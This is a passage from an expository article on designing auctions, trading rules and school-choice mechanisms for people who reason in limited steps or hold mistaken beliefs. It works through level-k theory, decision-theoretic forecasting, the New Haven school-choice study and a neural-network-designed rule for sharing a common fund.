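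With other distributions, the best mechanism depends on whether the designer knows the traders' levels. If she does, she can exploit their mistaken beliefs. Those beliefs determine how much she must pay to get the traders to report honestly, but the true distribution determines how often each trade takes place. She should therefore favour trades between types who meet more often than the traders think. Crawford calls this "tacit exploitation of predictably incorrect beliefs". The exploitation is benign, because she aims to increase the traders' own gains and the mechanism doesn't mislead them.

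Crawford also argues that such a mechanism could sometimes make every worthwhile trade happen, even between level-1 traders. This can't be right when both traders are level-1 and their values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They believe that reports are uniform whatever the true distribution, and their beliefs determine whether they report honestly, so the earlier arithmetic applies. They would need to expect a combined gain of 1/3, but they expect trade to create only 1/6.

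If the designer doesn't know the traders' levels, reporting honestly must be the best choice both for level-1 traders, who expect uniform reports, and for higher-level traders, who expect reports that follow the true distribution. Crawford concludes that the designer must then use a posted price, either fixed or random, and that a fixed one is best. Raising the price turns away some buyers but attracts some sellers. At the best price, which is 1/2 when values are uniform, these effects on total gains cancel out.

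The case for a posted price is strongest if the designer is also unsure how traders imagine level-0 play, because she then needs a rule that makes them report truthfully whatever they expect. If the rule only has to work for two known beliefs, a more complex payment schedule may work as well.

### Outcomes that hold at every level

Crawford's figures describe how well particular mechanisms perform. De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, ask which social choice functions a designer could achieve with any mechanism. They require the mechanism to produce the intended outcome for every combination of types and every combination of levels from 1 up to some limit of at least 2. The designer may choose how people imagine level-0 play.

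This freedom does not make many new goals achievable. De Clippel and colleagues prove that a social choice function can pass their test only if it is incentive compatible in the ordinary sense and meets a slightly stricter condition, that any lie that could change the outcome must make the liar strictly worse off on average.

The proof starts with a level-2 buyer, who expects to meet a level-1 seller. The mechanism gives the intended outcome at every combination of levels, so she gets the outcome intended for her true value if she plays her usual strategy, and the outcome intended for a different value if she acts as though she had that value. Her usual strategy is the best one for her, so she prefers the outcome for her true value. She would therefore also report her value honestly to a mediator if she expected the seller to be honest. The same holds for the seller, so honesty is an equilibrium.

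The argument requires no assumption about level-0 play. It works because the level-2 buyer predicts the outcome correctly even if she is wrong about the seller's level. The result restores half of the revelation principle. A direct mechanism may not reproduce the behaviour of level-k players in another mechanism, but the standard incentive constraints still limit what a designer can guarantee.

In the double auction, by contrast, the outcome depends on the traders' levels. Two level-1 traders trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The required difference is about 1/6 for two level-2 traders and 1/3 for a mixed pair. The outcome for two level-1 traders is not incentive compatible, because a buyer with a value of 0.5 never trades and would do better with the outcome meant for a buyer with a value of 0.75. A designer who is certain that everyone is at level 1 can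 still produce that outcome, but she can't guarantee it if some traders may be at level 2.

De Clippel and colleagues doubt that designers should treat people differently according to their level (how many steps ahead they think), since it has nothing to do with what they want. Doing so is also risky, and they cite as an example an auction that Crawford and three co-authors devised in 2009. It could earn the seller an arbitrarily large sum if both bidders' levels were odd, and nothing otherwise.

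### What level-0 play changes

Whether a designer can achieve an incentive-compatible goal depends partly on what level-0 players are assumed to do. If people imagine that level-0 players report honestly, level-1 players best respond to honest reports, as they would in equilibrium. De Clippel and colleagues show that the direct mechanism then works at every level for any goal that meets their condition.

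Crawford assumes instead that level-0 players send random reports regardless of their values, so a direct mechanism can give level-1 players the wrong idea of whom they are facing. De Clippel and colleagues suggest a remedy for private, independent values. Each person reports a type and any number between −1 and 1. The designer uses the reported type only if the number is on a short list she has announced. Otherwise she draws a type at random from the true distribution.

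A level-1 player thinks the others choose their numbers at random, so she doesn't expect any of them to pick one on the list. She expects the designer to replace their reports with types drawn from the true distribution, which is what she would face if they were honest. Her best response is to report honestly with a number from the list. Level-2 players expect the others to do this, so they do the same. The mechanism works for any goal that meets the condition and varies continuously with people's types. It lets a designer who faces players of several levels and a distribution that isn't uniform achieve many outcomes that a posted price can't.

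The remedy may fail if people don't imagine level-0 play this way. If the list contained only the number 0, for example, they might expect even an unthinking player to choose it. De Clippel and colleagues warn that level-0 play may depend on the mechanism and how it is described, and they recommend testing such designs in experiments.

When each person's information matters to the others, random level-0 play can make level-k implementation harder than equilibrium implementation. Suppose two people each see the result of their own coin toss, and both win a prize if an organiser correctly announces whether the results match. In equilibrium the organiser can just ask them. But a level-1 player expects the other player's message to be random and unrelated to the other's coin toss. She thinks the organiser will be right half the time whatever she says, so she has no reason to reveal her result.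 De Clippel and colleagues prove that no mechanism can guarantee the right announcement in such a case.

### Fixing who trades but not the price

A social choice function specifies the price as well as who gets the object. Kneeland (2017), in *Mechanism design with level-k types*, considers a designer who wants every worthwhile trade to happen but doesn't mind at what price. Kneeland shows that leaving the price open makes a big difference with level-k players, although it makes none in equilibrium, where the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out every choice of prices.

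In her example, the seller's cost is $2 or $6, the buyer's value is $3 or $7, and all four combinations are equally likely. The two should trade unless the cost is $6 and the value is $3. To make honesty as attractive as possible, the designer sets a price of $3 when the $3 buyer meets the $2 seller and $6 when the $7 buyer meets the $6 seller. The designer must still choose the price p for the $7 buyer and the $2 seller.

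If the $7 buyer is honest, she pays p or $6 with equal probability. If she claims to value the object at $3, she gets it for $3 half the time and otherwise gets nothing, so she expects to gain $2. She is honest only if p is at most $4. By the same calculation, the $2 seller is honest only if p is at least $5, so no single price makes both of them honest.

Kneeland's mechanism lets traders send messages that reveal their levels as well as their values. The price between the $7 buyer and the $2 seller then depends on both levels:

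| | Level-1 seller | Level-2 seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Level-1 buyer** | $4.50 | $6 |
| **Level-2 buyer** | $3 | $4.50 |

A level-2 buyer expects to meet a level-1 seller and pay $3, which is low enough that she reports honestly. A level-2 seller expects to meet a level-1 buyer and receive $6, which is high enough that he reports honestly too. If these two meet, they trade at $4.50, which is a worse price than either expected, but neither makes a loss. Level-1 traders expect random messages, so Kneeland adds a message that nobody at level 1 or 2 ever sends, with prices that make honesty the best response to random play.

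All the worthwhile trades therefore take place, without a subsidy and without anyone losing money. Kneeland extends the result to any number of evenly spaced values and any maximum level of reasoning. The same mechanism works whatever people believe about each other's values, and it still works if they expect others to be a mixture of lower levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy.

This is consistent with the theorem of de Clippel and colleagues, because Kneeland's goal allows several prices for the same pair of types. The designer can promise each side a different favourable price only because the two sides have incompatible expectations. If the traders learned from experience what to expect and reached an equilibrium, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem would apply again and some worthwhile trades would not happen.

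### Dropping correct expectations altogether

The level-k model is only one alternative to equilibrium. In *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, Rubbini (2023) asks more generally under which theories of behaviour incentive compatibility remains necessary. Players have rational expectations if they correctly anticipate each other's strategies.

A theory of behaviour may predict several ways of playing a mechanism. Rubbini's condition, weak solution consistency, requires that for each type of each player, there is at least one prediction under which she would not gain by acting like another of her types. This prediction need not be the same for everybody, so players may have conflicting and mistaken expectations.

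Suppose a theory satisfies the condition and a mechanism produces the same social choice function under every way of playing that the theory predicts. Then, under at least one of these ways of playing, each type of a player prefers the outcome intended for her to the outcomes intended for her other types. Because the outcomes are the same under all of them, every type of every player has this preference under the same function, which is therefore incentive compatible. Rubbini also proves a converse, so the theories that satisfy the condition are exactly those under which incentive compatibility remains necessary.

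The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem survives for the same reason. Its proof shows that no incentive-compatible function makes every worthwhile trade happen while leaving both sides willing to take part. The proof doesn't depend on the traders using equilibrium reasoning. The result also covers level-k models that allow for level-2 players, and rationalisability, which allows any behaviour consistent with everyone being rational, being certain that the others are, and so on.

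Some theories fail Rubbini's condition. If everyone is at level 1, players wrongly expect their opponents not to think, so their expectations about the outcome need not be right. In cursed equilibrium, people underestimate how much others' actions reveal about their information, as bidders do when they suffer the winner's curse. This theory satisfies the condition when values are private but can fail it when one person's information affects another's payoff.

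A third exception arises when people believe that others' tastes resemble their own. In the extreme case, each person is certain that everyone shares her type, so she thinks she is playing a game without private information. With at least three participants and some conditions on their preferences, a designer can then achieve any social choice function with Maskin's mechanism. The result requires participants to make an extreme mistake and the designer to use a very complicated mechanism, so it has little practical use.

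### Small mistakes in the designer's model

Bounded reasoning can also make a designer's task easier. A designer may be slightly wrong about what participants believe. For instance, she may assume that they know each other's preferences when they are only almost certain of them. She would like the outcome to stay close to the intended one despite such errors.

Marion Oury and Olivier Tercieux showed in 2012 that this requirement is very demanding under equilibrium. When players know each other's preferences, it implies a stronger version of Maskin's monotonicity condition. De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2021), in *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design*, find that it adds almost no restriction with level-k players. It can be met for any social choice function that satisfies their earlier condition and is continuous, meaning that similar types lead to similar outcomes.

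De Clippel and colleagues trace the difference to the people whom the designer left out of her model. If players reach equilibrium, the outcomes for these people must also be incentive compatible in every larger model that might be true. Under level-k reasoning, only the people in the original model need a reason to be honest, and for the rest, outcomes need only change gradually. The designer must still choose her mechanism carefully, because a tiny change in beliefs can cause a large change in a level-2 player's behaviour. The result covers only mistakes about beliefs and preferences, not mistakes about level-0 play.

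### Guaranteed outcomes and average results

Whether revenue equivalence survives depends on whether a designer wants to know what is achievable or how a particular mechanism will perform. Rubbini proves that it holds without rational expectations. If a designer can guarantee either of two payment rules while allocating an object in the same way, the two rules raise the same revenue on average, provided the lowest types pay the same under both. Yet Crawford reports that revenue equivalence fails for level-k bidders.

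An auction with two bidders shows that both are right. Suppose each bidder's value lies between 0 and 1 and falls below x with probability √x, so low values are common. In a second-price auction, bidders at level 1 and above bid their values, and the seller earns 1/6 on average. In the equilibrium of a first-price auction, each bidder bids a third of her value, and the seller also earns 1/6 on average. But a level-1 bidder who expects her rival to bid at random between 0 and 1 bids half her value. The higher of the two values averages 1/2, so the seller earns 1/4 on average from two level-1 bidders.

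If high values are common instead, and the chance of a value below x is x², the seller earns about 0.53 in equilibrium from either auction but only 0.4 from two level-1 bidders in the first-price auction. Rubbini's theorem doesn't apply to either case, because the first-price auction doesn't guarantee one set of payments. In the example with low values, level-2 bidders respond to level-1 bidders by bidding a third of their values, so the seller's revenue depends on the bidders' levels.

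The designer of the bilateral market faces the same choice between a guaranteed result and a gamble. When a level-1 trader meets a level-2 trader in the double auction, they realise 74% of the possible gains. If the population consists of these two levels and traders meet at random, the double auction beats the posted price only when more than about 56% of traders are at level 2, and beats the truthful mechanism only when more than about 80% are. The designer can't learn from the theorems about achievable outcomes whether she has that many level-2 traders, so she needs data.

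The designer should also expect players to make mistakes. Crawford and de Clippel et al. both assume that everyone above level 0 chooses exactly the best response to their beliefs, but the models that best predict laboratory behaviour allow for frequent mistakes. If people sometimes send the wrong message, no mechanism that responds to messages can guarantee a particular outcome for every combination of types, so the designer has to compare mechanisms by their average results.

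## How does a designer choose rules from a forecast of behaviour?

To compare mechanisms by their average results, a designer needs a forecast of how players would behave under each one and a measure of how good each possible result would be.

Let b be a complete description of one way the game could go, including every participant's type and action. The forecast P(b | m) is the probability of b if the designer adopts mechanism m, and V(b, m) is the value she places on the result. The expected value of m is

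Σ P(b | m) × V(b, m),

where the sum runs over every possible b. She calculates this for each candidate and picks the highest. An equilibrium designer can use the same formula, with a forecast in which everyone is certain to play the equilibrium strategies.

The designer has a harder forecasting problem than a bidder does. A bidder can treat her rivals' bids as an uncertain quantity and estimate them from past auctions. A designer who changes the rules also changes the bids, so she may need to forecast bids under rules that nobody has played under. The article *Decision Analysis* argues that decision theory serves bidders in ordinary sealed-bid auctions better than game theory does, but claims only that it "competes well" in the design of auctions.

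### Comparing two auctions

A seller again offers a painting to two bidders with independent, uniform values between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, both auctions earn the seller 1/3 on average and always give the painting to the bidder who values it more.

However, the seller forecasts that people often bid more than the equilibrium amount. In a first-price auction, each bidder is equally likely to bid 50% or 70% of her value. In a second-price auction, she is equally likely to bid 100% or 120%. The two bidders choose their percentages independently.

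| Percentages the bidders use | Chance | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the lower one | 1/4 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0.410 | 0.361 |
| Both the higher one | 1/4 | 0.467 | 0.400 |
| **Average** | | **0.405** | **0.364** |

The painting can go to the wrong bidder only when the two bidders bid different percentages of their values. In the first-price auction, someone who bids 70% of her value beats a rival who bids 50%, even if the rival values the painting up to 1.4 times as much. The wrong bidder wins in 1/7 of these pairs, or 7.1% of all auctions. In the second-price auction, the bidder with the higher percentage can beat a rival who values the painting up to 1.2 times as much, so the wrong bidder wins in 1/12 of these pairs, or 4.2% of all auctions.

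The best auction therefore depends on what the seller wants.

| Forecast | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue | 0.405 | 0.364 |
| Chance that the wrong bidder wins | 7.1% | 4.2% |
| Bidders' average combined gain | 0.255 | 0.300 |
| Chance that revenue is below 0.2 | 12% | 33% |

A seller who wants revenue should choose the first-price auction, and so should one who must raise at least 0.2 to pay a debt. A public agency that wants the painting to go to the right person, or wants the bidders to do well, should choose the second-price auction.

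The wrong bidder wins only when the two values are fairly close, so these errors reduce the winner's average value by just 0.007 in the first-price auction and 0.002 in the second-price auction. An agency that cares about both revenue and the winner's value would have to give the winner's value about nine times as much weight as revenue to prefer the second-price auction.

Wolpert argues that an analyst should average the results over all the strategies people might use, because the result of an average strategy can be quite different. A simpler calculation assumes that everyone bids the average percentage, which is 60% in the first-price auction and 110% in the second-price one. It gives revenues of 0.400 and 0.367, which are nearly right, but it leaves out the chance that the wrong bidder wins.

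### When the designer doubts her forecast

Bidders may differ from one another, or they may all behave alike in a way the designer can't predict. Suppose everyone in the first-price auction follows the same advice, to bid either 50% or 70% of their value, but the seller doesn't know which. The bidder with the highest value always wins, and if the seller thinks the two are equally likely, he expects to earn 0.400, almost as much as before.

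His risk is very different, though. Suppose he sells 1,000 paintings, each to a new pair of bidders who value it at up to $1,000. If bidders choose their percentages independently, he can confidently expect to average about $405 per painting. If they all follow the same advice, he will average either $333 or $467, and selling more paintings does not reduce this uncertainty.

A test would help. If the seller learned that the advice was to bid 50%, he could switch to the second-price auction and earn $364 instead of $333. He has an even chance of learning this, so the information is worth about $15 per painting. A designer can use this calculation to decide whether an experiment is worth its cost.

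Ignoring uncertainty in an estimate can lead to bad decisions even when the estimate is right on average. The economist Charles Manski criticises "as-if optimization", his term for estimating a model and then making the decision that would be best if the estimate were exactly correct. Suppose a seller estimates that a buyer will pay up to $100, but the true limit is equally likely to be $80, $100 or $120. If he treats the estimate as certain, he asks for $100, sells two times out of three and earns $67 on average. If he asks for $80, he always sells and earns $80.

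### Predictive game theory

David Wolpert and the economist James Bono have developed a general method, called predictive game theory, for forecasting players' behaviour. It applies ordinary statistical inference to the players, as a scientist might to any other system she can't fully observe. Wolpert and Bono want a probability for every strategy profile (a choice of one strategy for each player), whereas an equilibrium analysis doesn't give even the relative probabilities of the equilibria.

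Part of their argument appeals to consistency axioms for reasoning under uncertainty. Those of the physicist Richard Cox imply that degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability, and those of the statistician Leonard Savage imply that a decision-maker should maximise expected value. Wolpert stresses that these axioms apply only to the forecaster, so the players need not be rational at all.

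Wolpert and Bono (2013) point out in *Predicting Behavior in Unstructured Bargaining with a Probability Distribution* that experiments on free-form bargaining typically produce many different agreements, whereas the standard theory predicts one.

To build a forecast, they start with the fact that a player's strategy may itself be random. She might choose action A with probability 70% and action B with probability 30%. The forecaster doesn't know these probabilities, so she needs a distribution over possible strategy profiles. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a profile q, given what she knows about the game, is proportional to

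(probability of q before considering the payoffs) × (how well q fits the payoffs).

Wolpert's *Statistical prediction of the outcome of a game* makes the first factor larger for more random strategies, in order to assume as little as possible about what the players will do beyond what the forecaster knows. The factor is proportional to exp(αS(q)), where α is a constant and S(q) = −Σ q(a) ln q(a) is the entropy, a measure of randomness. With two actions, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33. If α is 1, the even split starts out about 1.4 times as likely as the 90–10 split.

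The second factor accounts for the players' incentives through each player's sensitivity to differences in payoff, which Wolpert measures with λ, the parameter in the logit formula for quantal response. The logit formula gives the most probable strategies exactly for a single player who faces only chance, but quantal response equilibria only approximate the most probable profiles when several players face each other. Wolpert derives corrections to these approximations.

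Most strategy profiles are not a quantal response equilibrium for any value of λ, so with enough data a researcher can nearly always reject the logit version of that theory. Predictive game theory avoids this problem because it rules out no profile in advance, but that also makes it harder to prove wrong.

A designer who wants a single prediction has to say what she will use it for, because different kinds of error matter for different purposes. Condensing the forecast can also lose information. Suppose two drivers come from a country where everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, and the forecaster thinks the two customs equally likely. Each driver has a 50% chance of keeping left. If the forecaster treated the drivers as independent, she would predict that they will choose different sides half the time, although she knows that they never will. She needs the probability of each combination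 of players' actions, not just the probabilities of each player's actions.

The consistency argument doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. A designer who follows Savage's axioms uses her beliefs consistently, but she can believe almost anything. The entropy formula also depends on how the forecaster lists the actions. If bids of $10 and $20 are equally profitable, the logit formula gives each a probability of 50%. If bidders can submit the $10 bid online or by post, and the forecaster counts these as two actions, the probability of a $10 bid rises to 67%. Wolpert's definition of entropy includes a term that could correct for this, but he normally leaves it out.

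A designer can maximise expected value without accepting this method. She could, for example, use a quantal cognitive hierarchy fitted to laboratory data or a simulator trained on people's past choices.

### Choosing between mechanisms with several equilibria

Probabilities are especially useful when a mechanism has several equilibria. Bono and Wolpert (2009), in *How to Use Decision Theory to Choose Among Mechanisms*, demonstrate this with a Cournot game, in which companies choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They analyse three forecasting models: one based on quantal response, one on approximate equilibrium, and one that was new to economics. They also show that a designer who is unsure which model is right can assign each a probability and use those probabilities to take a weighted average of the forecasts.

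This example, simpler than theirs, shows why an equilibrium analysis may not be enough. Two companies can each pay $10 to run a plant and then produce as much as they like at no further cost. The price per unit is $12 minus total output. If both run, each produces 4 units in equilibrium and makes a profit of $6. If only one runs, it produces 6 units and makes $26. If a second company joined while the first still produced 6 units, it would do best to produce 3 units, but it would earn $9 in revenue and lose $1 overall.

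There are therefore three equilibria in which neither company randomises: both run, or either one runs alone. Consumers gain $32 when both run and $18 when only one does.

A regulator could offer each company $2 towards its running cost. Each company would then profit from running even if its rival ran too, so the only equilibrium is for both to run. Consumers gain $32 and the subsidies cost $4, for a net gain of $28. If the regulator offers nothing, consumers may gain more or less than $28, and she can't predict which from equilibrium theory alone.

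If she thinks that, without a subsidy, both companies will run with probability p and otherwise only one will, the expected gain is 18 + 14p. She should therefore pay the subsidy if p is below 5/7, or about 71%. A fuller forecast would also include outcomes that are not equilibria, such as both companies staying idle because each expects the other to run.

A designer could insist on a mechanism that has only good equilibria, as in Maskin's theory. Here, that would mean always paying the subsidy. If she has a probability for each outcome, she can work out whether ruling out bad equilibria is worth $4.

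### Auctioning airport slots

Bono and Wolpert also applied their method to ground delay programmes in the United States. When bad weather reduces the number of planes that can land at an airport, the authorities hold flights at their departure airports and assign them later arrival slots. An auction might give the earliest slots to the flights for which delay is most costly.

The usual argument for a second-price auction, that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, does not apply to these slots. An airline with several delayed flights, for example, may not know what one slot is worth until it knows which others it will get. Bono and Wolpert (2010), in *Analyzing policy risk and accounting for strategy*, therefore had no reason to expect the second-price auction to be more efficient than the first-price one.

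In their forecasts, it was nevertheless more efficient on average, and its efficiency varied less. It was also less likely to produce a large loss of efficiency and more likely to produce a large gain. When one auction is better on all these measures, the designer doesn't have to decide how much risk to accept in return for a higher average.

These results come from a model of how airlines would bid, not from actual slot auctions. *Decision-Theoretic Prediction and Policy Design of GDP Slot Auctions* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2014), a later analysis, was more cautious. It compared auctions with the current system for assigning slots and found that a second-price auction could lower the costs to society, but that more work was needed to determine which flight schedules would suit an auction.

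### School choice in New Haven

A study of school admissions in New Haven, Connecticut, used data on real participants. The city assigned students to high schools by a method close to immediate acceptance, also known as the Boston mechanism. Under immediate acceptance, each school first gives final places to students who ranked it first, using a lottery if there are too many. It then considers students who ranked it second. Under deferred acceptance, by contrast, a student loses nothing by ranking her favourite school first.

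Immediate acceptance has one advantage, which is that families can show how strongly they prefer a school. Suppose three schools have one place each, and three students value them as follows:

| | School A | School B | School C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| **Ben** | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| **Cat** | 7 | 5 | 0 |

Under deferred acceptance with a lottery, all three submit the same ranking, and each has an equal chance of getting each school. Each therefore expects a value of 4, for a total of 12. Under immediate acceptance, in one equilibrium Cat ranks B first while Ann and Ben rank A first. Cat is sure of B and gets 5, and Ann and Ben each have an even chance of A and also expect 5. All three are better off than under deferred acceptance, and the total rises to 15.

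This depends on them judging their chances correctly. Suppose Ann and Ben wrongly believe that A is hopeless and rank B first, while Cat wrongly believes that B will still be available as a second choice and ranks A first. Cat then gets A, and Ann and Ben draw lots for B. The total is only 9, lower than under deferred acceptance. Which mechanism is better in practice depends on how often families make such mistakes, and theory can't settle that.

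For *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman, 2020), interviewers visited the homes of 417 families with children about to start high school. They asked each family which schools it liked best and how likely it thought admission would be under various hypothetical applications. To find the true chances, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the actual applicants and ran the assignment procedure on each sample.

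The families' estimates of their admission chances were wrong by 37 percentage points on average. They underestimated their chances by 12 points at schools they ranked first and overestimated them by 30 points at schools they ranked second. Most did not realise how much ranking a school second would hurt their chances. When asked about this directly, only 21% chose the right answer from three options, fewer than the third expected from guessing. Yet only 5% described the process as difficult.

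Many families were trying to be strategic. Among those who applied, 32% ranked a school first that was not their favourite. In about half of these cases, their favourite would have been easier to get into than the school they ranked first. Families who thought they had a good chance at their favourite school were more likely to rank it first. Once the researchers took these beliefs into account, the true chances had no detectable effect on whether families ranked their favourite first.

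Kapor and colleagues then estimated a model in which each family submits the application that seems best given its own beliefs. They used the model to predict outcomes under other arrangements, and expressed the gains as an equivalent reduction in the distance travelled to school.

| Change from the existing mechanism | Average effect on families |
|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, using measured beliefs | gain of 3.9 miles |
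| Deferred acceptance, assuming beliefs are already correct | loss of 1.8 miles |
| Same mechanism, but all families learn their true chances | gain of 4.5 miles |

Which mechanism ranks higher thus depends on whether researchers measure families' beliefs or assume that they are correct. The assumption favours the existing mechanism because it treats mistakes as preferences. If a family avoids its favourite school because it underestimates its chance of admission, a researcher who assumes correct beliefs will conclude that it didn't like the school much. An arts school was the favourite of 19% of the families surveyed but came first on only 11% of applications, while a science and engineering school was the favourite of 10.5% but came first on 22%.

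Immediate acceptance, the existing mechanism, would be slightly better than deferred acceptance if every family knew its true chances. But the researchers found that information would have to almost eliminate families' errors about their chances before immediate acceptance did as well as deferred acceptance. It is also unclear how to achieve this, since 89% of families had already used an official source of information, such as a school visit or the district's catalogue, and those families were hardly more accurate than the rest.

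The forecast for deferred acceptance assumes that families would rank schools truthfully, which many people in other studies fail to do. Kapor and colleagues tried other assumptions in a version where families could list at most four schools. The gain was 3.5 miles if everyone was truthful, 1.2 miles if three quarters of families kept submitting their old applications, and indistinguishable from zero only if nobody changed their application.

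The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. When the researchers left out the costs of taking part and families' decisions about whether to accept a place, the gain from deferred acceptance fell from 3.9 miles to 0.9. The loss they found when assuming correct beliefs also shrank, from 1.8 miles to 0.2. Families were interviewed after learning their results, which might have affected their memories, although several checks found little sign of this.

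The model also takes families' knowledge of the schools as given. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues show in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* that mistaken beliefs matter even under a strategy-proof mechanism, because they affect how people search for schools. For example, someone too confident of getting a place may stop looking too early. Websites that show applicants their chances as they apply can help them search better.

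### Whose welfare should count when people make mistakes?

To calculate an expected value, the designer must decide what counts as a good result for the participants. Economists usually infer this from people's choices, but the inference fails if some choices are mistakes.

Kapor and colleagues use each family's beliefs to predict its application, but use the true chances of admission to judge how well the family does. Suppose a family values its favourite school at 10 and believes it has a 60% chance of getting in, when the true chance is 20%. It will turn down a guaranteed place at a school it values at 4, because it expects 6 from trying for its favourite. At the true chance, it can expect only 2. A designer who used the 6 to judge mechanisms would favour those that lead families to overestimate their chances.

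Judging results by people's own tastes and the true probabilities is reasonable when their mistakes are about facts, but harder when the designer can't tell mistakes from tastes. Suppose people choose between two options worth 5 and 3, and the logit formula with λ = 1 correctly predicts that 88% will choose the better one. If the other 12% are making a mistake, people get 4.76 on average, and the designer could raise this to 5 by removing the worse option.

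But the formula also fits people who never make mistakes and differ in their tastes. In that case, 5 and 3 are averages, and 12% of people prefer the second option. People then get about 5.13 on average, and removing the second option would lower this to 5. The two readings give the same forecast for the original choice but opposite advice about whether to remove the second option. More data of the same kind can't show which reading is right, which is why the New Haven researchers asked families about their preferences and beliefs separately.

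The false answers in the experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson raise the same difficulty. They may have been mistakes, or participants may have given them deliberately to protect themselves against the less likely outcome.

A designer could instead apply her own standard, such as test scores, but she may then overrule people who know something she doesn't. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) reviews research from Trinidad and Tobago that measured schools' effects on dropout, arrests, teenage motherhood and employment as well as on academic results. The evidence suggests that parents in some places recognise these broader benefits and choose schools partly for them. A designer who looked only at test scores would mistake such choices for errors.

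Mistakes also move gains from one person to another. In the earlier second-price example, overbidding raises the seller's revenue from 0.333 to 0.364, but the bidders lose slightly more than the seller gains. A private seller may ignore this loss, but a government selling on behalf of the public has reason to count it.

In New Haven, the model predicts that deferred acceptance would make about 40% of families better off, leave 30% unaffected and make roughly 30% worse off. Kapor and colleagues suggest that some of those who lose may be families who judge their chances correctly and benefit from the existing mechanism because others don't. The predicted average gain of 3.9 miles counts these losses in full. A designer who thought nobody was entitled to benefit from other people's mistakes would give these families' losses less weight and see a stronger case for deferred acceptance.

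## Do rules designed on simulated people work on real people?

Kapor and colleagues used their forecast to compare a handful of arrangements for New Haven's schools. A designer who wants to search through thousands of possible rules can't interview families about each one or try each one in a laboratory. She can instead build simulated participants, try as many rules on them as she likes, and keep real people for the final test. Such simulation-based design usually follows these steps:

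1. Record how people play under some initial rules.
2. Build simulated participants that imitate the recorded play.
3. Run candidate rules on the simulated participants, and adjust the rules until the results stop improving.
4. Test the best rule on new people, alongside rival rules.
5. Add the new records to the old ones and repeat.

A long search can find rules that succeed in simulation only because the simulated people behave differently from real ones, so the designer still has to test the rules on new people.

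### Testbeds before neural networks

Designers tested rules in artificial markets long before they could automate the search for them. In the 1990s, before the United States first auctioned radio spectrum, Charles Plott and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology had people bid under the proposed rules in a laboratory.

Other economists replaced the people with simple programs, an approach they call agent-based modelling. Leigh Tesfatsion has used it to test rules for wholesale electricity markets, with simulated power companies that learn from experience which offers earn the most. In 2017 Iris Lorscheid and Matthias Meyer used it to study company budgeting, with simulated managers of limited rationality.

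In most agent-based models, researchers specify by hand both how the participants behave and which rules the designer may choose. In *Deep mechanism design* (2025), Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues argue that this limits the search to rules the researchers can imagine. They and others have turned to neural networks, which can represent a far wider range of behaviour and rules.

### Dividing a common fund

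In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) applied the full procedure to the investment game from *HCMD-zero*. Four players put coins into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it. One player always receives ten coins at the start of each round. The other three receive the same amount as each other, either two, four, six, eight or ten coins depending on the group.

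The researchers compared their learned rule with three standard ones. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share of the fund. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 coins for every coin she contributed. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the fraction of her own coins that each player contributed. Suppose the richer player contributes five of her ten coins, and the other three each contribute all four of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows:

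| Rule | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a drawback. Under the egalitarian rule, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, and contributions fell over time in an experiment with 756 people. Contributions rose under the libertarian rule, but that rule preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule can give the richer player a reason to contribute less. In the example, when the other three players contribute all their coins, she ends the round with 8.8 coins if she contributes everything and 10 if she contributes nothing. In the experiment, poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but richer players did not increase their contributions.

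### Training the players and the rule

Koster and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, whose memory lets it use information from earlier rounds, to imitate players. It receives every player's endowment, last contribution and last payout, and estimates the probability that a given player will next contribute each number of coins from 0 to 10. They used data from about 4,000 people in pilot games for training and checked the predictions on 384 others.

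They used a simpler model for votes. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a player's vote was how much each rule had paid her in proportion to her endowment. The virtual players therefore vote for one rule over another with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d)),

where d is the difference between the two rules' total payouts to the player, divided by her endowment per round. If one rule pays a player with two coins a round two coins more over the whole game, d is 1 and she votes for it 80% of the time. A player with ten coins a round needs ten extra coins to be equally likely to vote for it. A designer seeking votes therefore has two reasons to favour the poorer players, since there are three of them and their votes are cheaper.

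The researchers then trained another network to divide the fund. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, here the number of votes. The network had no memory, so its division depended only on the current round's endowments and contributions. It competed for votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among 100 candidate rules on the virtual players. Training took 10,000 updates with 1,024 simulated games each, or about ten million games in all.

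The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that a player who contributes less than about half of her coins gets almost nothing back.

### How people voted

In the main test, new participants played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in either order, and then voted for the one they wanted to play again. Each of the four votes raised the chosen rule's chance of being used in a final set of paid rounds by 25 percentage points, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference. The table also includes two later tests, which compared the learned rule with a rule trained on "rational" players and with human referees.

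| Rival | Voters | Voted for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on "rational" players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

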